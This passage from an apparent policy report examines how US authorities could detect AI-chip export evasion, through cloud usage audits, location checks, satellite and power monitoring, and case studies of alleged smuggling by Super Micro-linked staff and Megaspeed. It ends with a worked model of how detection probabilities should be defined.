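A cloud provider's own records are the most direct evidence of who uses its chips. Ansari notes that providers already record the type and number of chips each customer reserves, the hours of use, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they consume. Providers need this information to bill customers and detect fraud, so an auditor would not have to install anything.

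Suppose Douro's drug-company customers rent a total of 1,800 H100s. In March they cut back to 300, and a new customer in Singapore reserves 1,500. Douro's records would show the date, the number of chips and the paying account. The new customer's capacity is 23.7 million TPP, nearly twice the threshold in section 744.24, so an auditor would have good reason to ask who owns the customer. The records would not show this, so the auditor would have to check the customer's KYC file.

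Some changes of user would leave even the bill unchanged. If Douro rents chips to a reseller, and the reseller replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, Douro still bills the same account for the same chips. The same is true if a restricted company buys one of Douro's customers, as in the earlier drug company example.

Avellar and Grunewald propose regular audits of how much computing each customer receives, which they call compute provisioning audits. The provider would calculate each customer's use as follows:

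operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

The formula gives the total work done over a period, whereas section 744.24 limits the capacity available at one time. Each of the three rentals below provides 24,000 chip-days, enough for about 8.2 × 10²³ operations at 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed.

| H100s rented | Days | Operations | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million TPP? |
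|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 million | No |
| 800 | 30 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 1,600 | 15 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 25.3 million | Yes |

An audit that recorded only operations could not distinguish between these customers. To enforce the new rule, an audit would have to record how many chips each customer could use at once.

The proposed reports would come only twice a year. If the Singaporean customer began on 1 January and BIS first saw its name in a report covering January to June, the customer would already have used 9,000 chip-months. With monthly reports, the figure could be nearer 1,500. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits "medium". They add that providers would probably have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, to catch a customer that divides its rentals among several of them.

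Usage data may also give a rough idea of what customers run. According to Ansari, software trained on data from a supercomputing centre has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. This could help check a claim that a customer runs only a recommender system, but the result comes from cooperative conditions, and no one has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. At the same accuracy, it would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 workloads. The measurements may also be much the same whether a Chinese or a European company is training a given kind of model.

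The main objection to these audits is privacy. Someone with a customer's usage records could work out when it was training a new model and how much it was spending, even without seeing its data. Foreign customers may not want the US government or a private auditor to have that information. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that monitoring without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They favour limiting monitoring to very large users and using technical methods that keep the data confidential.

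A limited audit would be enough for most of section 744.24, because the auditor would not have to read a customer's code or data. Ansari describes a similar proposal, in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total approaches a threshold. An auditor is more likely to need access to code or data for the recommender-system exemption.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

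Nvidia developed a form of location checking while its industry was opposing a law that could require it. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for customers to monitor their chips. It estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia told Reuters that it could identify the country, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

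Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an account by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill. He said that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's own product supports his claim that tracking is possible.

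Nvidia announced further checks on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to a Senate committee. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world from all manufacturers.

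The new requirement applies to companies whose business is renting out chips. For them, renting to a restricted customer may be a greater risk than a server going missing, and a location check would not detect that customer. Nvidia says it is separately applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access.

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. That version, as Rehman quotes it, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether they have gone to a forbidden destination.

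The term covers periodic audits at the buyer's site as well as delay-based checks. Draft text published by the House Rules Committee also accepts periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still has secure control of its chips. Rehman reads the March text as requiring only one of the options, with the department choosing which. On that reading, the Act could take full effect without any chip having to respond to a landmark server. A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

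The bill is now close to becoming law. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill, the last approval its supporters needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline stays in the bill and the president signs it this month, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

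Tracking under the Act would mainly reveal when chips had moved. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. They would need information from another source to form that suspicion. Another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions on remote access.

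Some opponents fear that the mandate would weaken chips' security or lead to remote control of them. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that policymakers could later require "kill switches" to disable chips remotely, because researchers have already proposed related mechanisms. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of the bill, replies by quoting a clause that bars interpreting the Act as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. The clause answers the objection to this bill, but it cannot bind a later Congress. According to Infobae, Foster has already announced a stricter proposal for next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

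### Searching for unknown data centres

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect the country's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Smuggled chips may likewise be in an undeclared data centre, and researchers have proposed looking for such sites in satellite images and electricity records.

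In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) analyse how well data centres of different sizes could be detected. They write about international agreements on AI, but an agency looking for smuggled chips would face the same physical limits. They assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt each. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is the feature easiest to see from above.

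| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | In power use: factories, cryptocurrency mines and several hundred or more other data centres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on a roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

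A site for 10,000 chips can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. An installation of 100 chips can fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

The best direct test of satellite detection is small. Koopmanschap and Barten report results from a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that level (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to show that small sites cannot be detected, because a method that found half of them would still miss four in a row about once in every 16 attempts. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap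 and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of sites found. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary buildings, a search of a million would produce 1,000 false leads. Electricity records can also produce false alarms, because smelters, chip factories and telephone exchanges draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other activity as AI training.

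Searching both satellite images and electricity records would help, since a site that looks ordinary from above may still use a surprising amount of electricity. Satellites can photograph a site without the host country's permission, but getting electricity records requires a utility's cooperation. American officials might get that cooperation in Malaysia but are unlikely to get it in China. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods.

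These results apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. An operator that conceals a site can weaken both signals, for instance by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if operators actively conceal them, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

They also compare this approach with tracing chips through sales and company records. They report that Epoch AI had located the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it searched only for large sites, and had traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Finding a chip's owner therefore seems easier than finding the chip, at least for outsiders using public sources.

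Even the favourable results leave a large gap for export controls. The 758 H100s that exceed the threshold in section 744.24 need about 0.76 MW at 1 kilowatt each, less than a tenth of the level at which Clymer's classifier succeeded. Douro's 2,000 chips would need about 2 MW. Finding a large data centre in China would also not prove smuggling, because it might contain Chinese chips, licensed H200s or equipment from before the controls.

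Power readings may be more useful at a known site. If Douro's consumption fell from 2 MW to 1 MW and stayed there, an inspector could soon find out whether half of its chips had been removed from the site or its customers had less work.

### Which changes each mechanism can reveal

The table compares how well the mechanisms would detect the three changes that could let a restricted company use Douro's chips. None of the mechanisms would reliably reveal Willow's purchase of Douro's parent. Enforcers would still depend on company records or a report from Douro to learn of it.

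| Mechanism | Change of place | Change of owner | Change of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | Yes, once the chip is online, but not in transit | No | No |
| On-site inspection | Yes, on the day of the visit | Only if inspectors can examine ownership and loan records | Only if inspectors can examine customer contracts |
| Video inspection | Yes, but easier to stage | No | No |
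| Random return request | Yes, for the chips selected | Possibly after a sale of the machines, but not after a sale of shares | No |
| Provisioning audit, using billing and usage records | Only indirectly, if the capacity on offer falls | No | Yes, for the provider's direct customers, but not for those behind a reseller |
| Software that classifies workloads | No | No | Possibly a change in the type of work, but not who is doing it |
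| Satellite images | Possibly, if the chips go to a large new site | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Possibly, from a lasting fall at a known site or a large new load elsewhere | No | No |

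## What was visible in known cases, and when

In most known cases, someone had reason to be suspicious months or years before anyone cut off the supply of chips. A private party, such as a bank or the seller's compliance department, usually held the evidence, and outsiders learned of it only when prosecutors or journalists published it.

These cases cannot show how often warning signs fail, because they include only evasion that somebody eventually caught. They leave out evaders nobody noticed and dishonest buyers whom a salesperson turned away early. They probably also make the authorities look faster than they are, because the cases with the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. For example, a diversion in 2025 that leads to charges in 2028 would not appear on any list compiled today.

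### Super Micro and Company-1

Super Micro, an American company, builds AI servers around chips from Nvidia and others. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed an unnamed South-East Asian business, "Company-1", to buy about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. These are allegations, and the men are presumed innocent.

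The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors specifically trace a smaller amount to China, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, although Epoch AI quotes a passage of the indictment alleging that most of Company-1's orders ended up there.

Super Micro's compliance staff were the first people known to have had doubts. As Company-1's orders grew, they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

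Neither Nonpro Archive nor Epoch AI dates the first hold. Epoch AI attributes it to BIS and says the charges came long afterward, which would mean the government distrusted Company-1 well before it said so. Nonpro Archive's version seems more likely, because an executive could persuade colleagues to release a shipment but could hardly overrule a federal agency.

In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Allegedly, the real servers had gone to China and the conspirators had put non-working replicas in their place. A CNN report carried by the television station KION describes an audit in which Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas while the auditor was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

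The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas, and security cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Prosecutors filed charges three months later, so the ruse may not have fooled the inspectors for long, if at all. In *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang*, Super Micro's chief executive says that the schemes deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team, and describes the company as a victim. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. It has cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

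The public charges came seven months after the August audit. Even an honest audit that August would have come about three months too late to stop the $510 million of servers shipped over a few weeks in the spring, which were a fifth of everything Company-1 bought in two years. The holds offered a much better chance of interception than any later inspection.

The buyer's name came from the press. Bloomberg reported on 8 May 2026 that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme, according to MGR Online's *งานเข้า! สหรัฐฯ สงสัยว่าชิป Nvidia ถูกลักลอบส่งขาย 'จีน' ผ่านบริษัทใน 'ไทย'*, a Thai version of a Reuters story. Bloomberg's sources also named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba said that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.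 Reuters could not reach OBON.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, involves doubts about ownership as well as missing chips. Nobody has charged the company with an offence. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore in 2023. By mid-2024 the new company had committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year.

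The US government normally does not comment on open investigations, but it published a chronology of this one on 16 November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the chronology, and the table combines it with press reports, chiefly Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*.

| Date | Event | Who could have known then |
|---|---|---|
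| 2023 | 7Road sets up the Singaporean unit that becomes Megaspeed | Probably any supplier that checked its origins |
| 2024 | BIS notices suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opens an inquiry | BIS |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales | BIS and Nvidia |
| June 2025 | BIS and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive; Nvidia puts it on a "no-sell" list | BIS, Singapore, Nvidia and Megaspeed |
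| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million | Malaysian customs, and later anyone with the trade data |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department reportedly asks BIS to pause its work | The two agencies |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | Everyone |

The earliest signal concerned Megaspeed's ownership. Its orders would have fallen under the headquarters test if it had a Chinese parent company. C4ADS found possible Chinese ties among its ultimate owners, but these do not prove that it had a Chinese parent, because an ultimate owner can be a person rather than a company. Nvidia denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had any Chinese ties. The government's chronology does not identify the rule that Megaspeed may have broken.

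The second signal was a gap between the number of chips imported and the number Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, whereas Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000.

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports

Nvidia had told the US government that its inspections found the hardware where it should be. According to Bloomberg, as reported by Business Today, Nvidia's calculations had left out about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through other hardware companies. Inspectors working from an incomplete list can find everything on it and still miss a third of the chips. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but would not say how many chips it had counted.

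The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. If Nvidia compiled its catalogue before the 17,544 chips arrived in November 2025, those chips alone would explain up to 35 per cent of the difference. Even a complete count would show only where the chips were, not who used them. Megaspeed, a cloud company, could have rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers at a time when most lawyers thought that was lawful.

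Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. More than $800 million of equipment containing the chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months after mid-July 2025, according to shipping records in a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The November import probably accounts for most of that. The newspaper says that Nvidia at times "flouted its own block list", but Megaspeed also bought from server makers, and stopping those sales would have required their cooperation. Nvidia says that it takes smuggling allegations seriously and is cooperating with the investigation.

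An Entity List entry in the summer of 2025 could have blocked only about 13 per cent of the 136,000 chips, if Bloomberg's total includes the November import. The other 118,000 or so had already arrived. But the later chips were far more powerful than most of the earlier ones. By TPP, the 17,544 GB300s equal about 59,000 H100s.

Another signal appeared in China after the chips had arrived there. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Blackwell Tech Used At China Site Tied To Alice Huang* carries Bloomberg's late November 2026 report that two firms had described Blackwell hardware in loan documents. The hardware was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chair. One of the firms, which overlaps significantly with Megaspeed, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. Reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that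 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made it. Gigabyte declined to say who bought it. The rack holds 72 of the chips, and nobody has shown that it came from Megaspeed, so it accounts for little of the 50,000.

BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert chips. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. One of the six is a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denies ever having diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says that it complies with the law and that Singapore's own investigation ended without action against it.

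Even the scope of the listing is disputed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* quotes an objection from Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the confusion over subsidiaries, that the entry lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology. The footnote matters because Taiwanese factories make most of these chips. BIS rejects his reading and says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

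### Three smaller smuggling cases

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, concerned exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Because that figure includes attempts, some of the chips may never have reached China. This was the alleged relabelling scheme described earlier, which had run since 2023. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* names Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston company, who had pleaded guilty, and two men in custody, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Hsu had received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China. His bank could presumably see the transfers, but Chinese customers routinely pay American companies for lawful goods, so the bank would also have needed to know what he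 was buying. Nvidia responded that even second-hand sales of its older products receive strict scrutiny.

The next case came to light at a much later stage. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian whose company, Earthmade Computer, had allegedly smuggled servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) puts their value at more than $300 million. Most of the dates here come from Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. In January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, and they went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An email to a Malaysian government official later allegedly confirmed that a buyer in China had received them. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or some 8,500 chips if each held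 eight.

Between January and October 2024, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods and seldom pay for them, so the payments were a warning sign to anyone who knew they were for goods. The arrest came two years after the last payment, and the charges against Lui are unproven.

ALX Solutions, a Californian company, gave an earlier signal than either. Morrison Foerster note that its founders formed it just 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it went on to ship. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022. Epoch AI puts the quantity at about 1,600 H100s. ALX failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, so BIS had direct evidence at some point before the charges.

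### A rental that lawyers considered lawful

In the Indonesian rental described earlier, by contrast, the parties knew INF Tech would be the customer before anyone bought the Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Aivres, a server maker partly owned by Inspur, helped the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat sign up INF Tech as a client. Indosat then bought 32 racks from Aivres for about $100 million, and technicians installed them in October 2025. The Journal published its account the following month.

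PC Gamer says the racks went to China, but Tan places them in an Indonesian data centre. Tan's version fits the rest of the story better, because export lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules, and they would probably not have said that if the Blackwell chips were in Shanghai.

INF Tech said it does no military research and obeys US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks, and Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. A former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the Diffusion Rule would have let the government scrutinise the customers behind such purchases. Without the rule, that scrutiny was left to the companies. Neither the seller nor the operator had a reason to report the deal, and no one tried to stop it.

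BIS's new reading of its 2023 controls has made the Indosat deal less clearly legal. Indosat reportedly ordered the chips after it had signed INF Tech, so BIS could argue that they were "for" a Chinese company. Every lawyer consulted in 2025 regarded the case as lawful avoidance. BIS could now record it as a violation, although a court might not agree.

The table compares the delays. The dates in the second column are the earliest that can be established, and some people probably had suspicions sooner.

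| Case | Earliest dated signal | Who could see it | First public action by the US government | Delay | What had moved by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | August 2025 audit, after undated holds | Compliance staff | Charges, March 2026 | At least 7 months | At least $510 million of servers, allegedly most of $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | BIS inquiry, 2024 | BIS | Chronology and Entity List entry, November 2026 | At least 22 months | 136,000 chips imported, number diverted unknown |
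| Gatekeeper | Undated payments from China | The recipient's bank | Charges, December 2025 | Unknown, but the scheme ran for about two years | Part or all of $160 million |
| Earthmade | Payments from shipping companies, from January 2024 | The company's bank | Arrest, October 2026 | About 33 months | Over $300 million of servers |
| ALX Solutions | New company, autumn 2022 | Sellers | Charges, August 2025 | About 33 months | About 1,600 chips |
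| INF Tech | Contract with Indosat, 2025 | Aivres and Indosat | None | None | About 2,300 chips in use |

### What Nvidia could have noticed

After Lui's arrest, officials and other critics publicly asked why Nvidia had not spotted such customers itself. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, gives their main example. OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its servers would have needed. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a project of that size would have been well known. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which would need about 130 megawatts under the planning assumptions used earlier for Meridian's order.

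Nvidia's spokesperson answered that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company added that a start-up can borrow against its servers, including to pay for data-centre space, and that American companies obey the law as it stands, not as critics would like it to be.

The answer is partly convincing. New cloud companies do order hardware before their buildings are ready, and a rule against selling to them would favour the largest operators. OBON also ordered from Super Micro, whose staff had leases that appeared to show enough space, so Nvidia may have known less than Super Micro did. But the answer is a poor explanation for two years of purchases. Servers lose value quickly, so a growing company that has nowhere to install its first billion dollars' worth has little reason to accept another billion dollars' worth.

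It is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier statements. According to The Business Times, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a think-tank researcher, in the spring of 2025 that the company prevented smuggling partly by checking whether customers had enough power to run their chips. They said it also checked customers' backers and looked for Chinese owners. If Nvidia checked customers' power supply, it should at least have asked about OBON's.

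Morrison Foerster points out that BIS guidance from May 2025 named inadequate power, cooling and space as signs of possible diversion. The $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May of that year, so a seller could argue that the most specific warning came only as the servers were being shipped, though this argument would not apply to later orders.

In February 2025 Singaporean police arrested three men over shipments of Nvidia technology to Malaysia and possibly China. Later that year Nvidia's chief executive said there was no evidence of diversion and that AI systems were too heavy to smuggle easily. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million, and one of the defendants had asked by text message for a driver with a forklift.

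### Why suspicion did not stop the shipments

The knowledge standard is part of the explanation. As Avellar and Grunewald note, it also protects Nvidia and the server makers when a reseller diverts their chips without their knowledge. Super Micro's compliance staff asked questions about Company-1, and the false leases allegedly satisfied them. Foreign resellers are liable too, but on its own BIS can do little more than fine them, and a criminal case depends on arrest or extradition. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges against him.

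Sellers also have commercial reasons to accept an explanation. Refusing an order costs them revenue at once, while a penalty may come years later or never. Liaw, the executive who allegedly worked to remove the holds, worked in business development, so he was also responsible for bringing in sales. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, according to the New York Times investigation. The Times also estimates that Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding that team.

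Daniel Newman, who runs a technology research firm, defended the company in the same article. He said it had made its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should state exactly what they want. The rules on which chips a company may sell to whom changed often between 2022 and 2026, so his complaint is reasonable on that point, but it does not excuse sales to a customer on the company's own block list. Nvidia has since announced that it will appoint a chief compliance officer, in addition to requiring location software for some customers.

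BIS has limited means to catch what sellers miss. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. Morrison Foerster reports that Congress increased the budget by 23 per cent for fiscal year 2026 and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. That would have to cover every kind of good that BIS controls, and it is less than a fifth of what Company-1 alone spent on servers. Avellar and Grunewald think this would not close the gap, and they favour checks by exporters and private auditors because these need few extra government staff.

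BIS had identified Megaspeed by 2024, and a shortage of money does not explain the delay that followed. A shortage of proof does not explain it either, because BIS eventually listed Megaspeed without any charges. Business Today relays a report that BIS staff had to route requests involving Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the agency, after Nvidia's general counsel telephoned him. Staff considered this highly unusual, although Kessler later told them to handle the case by the book. The Justice Department reportedly asked for a pause towards the end of 2025.

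Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to wait so that a suspect does not learn of an investigation and destroy evidence. Megaspeed already knew of the investigation because officials had questioned its chief executive in June 2025. A pause could still have protected a criminal case, for instance by preventing two agencies from interviewing the same witnesses, but it left the company free to import.

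Wider policy may also have played a part. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and the government had held off listing the Chinese companies DeepSeek and CXMT. The timing suggests a connection with the trade agreement under which BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, though the agreement would not explain the months between the June inspection and October.

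Politicians disagree about who was responsible. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed Commerce, and President Trump then backed the Commerce Secretary. In their joint statement, the two departments defended their record, saying that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations and that Commerce's penalties across all export-control cases had risen eighteen-fold since the previous administration.

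Republican Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have required BIS to decide on the listing within 30 days. If such a deadline had run from the June 2025 inspection, BIS would have had to decide by July, about four months before the 17,544 chips arrived in Malaysia.

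## What a detection probability means

The Justice and Commerce Departments cited six chip-smuggling investigations in their defence, but these could cover most of the smuggling or very little of it. Judging the departments' record requires knowing how much evasion they missed. But a claim such as "evaders face a 30 per cent chance of detection" is undefined unless it specifies what counts as one act of evasion, how long the search lasts, who is searching, and whether the evasion must be discovered before it is complete.

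### Cases, chips and companies

Suppose four companies made ten illegal shipments last year. One company made seven shipments of 100 chips each, and the other three companies each made one shipment of 1,100 chips. Customs officers stopped the first company's seventh shipment and found evidence of the earlier six in the company's records. Nobody has discovered the other three companies.

| What the percentage counts | Found | Total | Rate |
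|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Shipments | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Chips | 700 | 4,000 | 17.5% |
| Shipments stopped before completion | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Chips stopped before completion | 100 | 4,000 | 2.5% |

An official could claim a detection rate of 70 per cent and a critic 2.5 per cent, and both could be right if they were measuring different things. Epoch AI defines its detection rate as a share of diverted compute, so its central guess of 25 per cent does not mean that a quarter of smugglers get caught.

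A detection probability also depends on the period it covers and on who detects the evasion. If a journalist uncovers one of the large shipments two years from now, the share of chips discovered by anyone will rise from 17.5 to 45 per cent, but the share discovered by the authorities will not change.

Nuclear inspectors faced similar questions in the 1970s. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turned its aim of "timely detection" into four numbers: the amount of material diverted, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A comparable goal for chips, again with invented numbers, would be a 90 per cent chance of discovering within 30 days any diversion of 1,000 or more H100s, with false alarms for no more than 1 per cent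 of honest buyers.

Such a goal can be precise and still allow too much time. The IAEA estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but its goal for detecting a diversion of that material was one month. Inspectors could detect the diversion about three weeks after the state had finished the components and still meet the goal. Cochran adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The 30-day goal for chips would likewise be too long for a shipment that reaches its buyer in 20 days.

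### Discovery over time

For an arrangement that continues for months, let h be the chance that somebody discovers it in a given month if nobody has done so already. It stays hidden for one month with probability 1 − h and for t months with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so:

chance of discovery within t months = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

If h is 5 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of discovery is about 26 per cent over 6 months (1 − 0.95⁶) and 71 per cent over 24 months (1 − 0.95²⁴). Even if the authorities are no better at spotting rentals than takeovers, they have a 71 per cent chance of discovering a two-year rental before it ends, but only a 5 per cent chance of discovering a share sale before completion if it closes a month after signing.

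The authorities would discover 71 per cent of the customers but prevent a smaller share of the computing, because many of the discoveries come late. With the same 5 per cent chance of discovery each month, the average customer would have access for 14.2 of the 24 months, even if the provider closed the account at the end of the month of discovery. The authorities would therefore prevent 41 per cent of the use. If they needed another three months to have the account closed, they would prevent only 33 per cent.

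The formula also assumes that every rental is equally easy to discover. Suppose half of all rentals have a 10 per cent monthly chance of discovery and the other half, hidden behind resellers, have none. The average monthly chance at the start is still 5 per cent, but after 24 months the authorities have found only 46 per cent of all rentals. That is nearly all of the visible half, and they will never find the hidden half.

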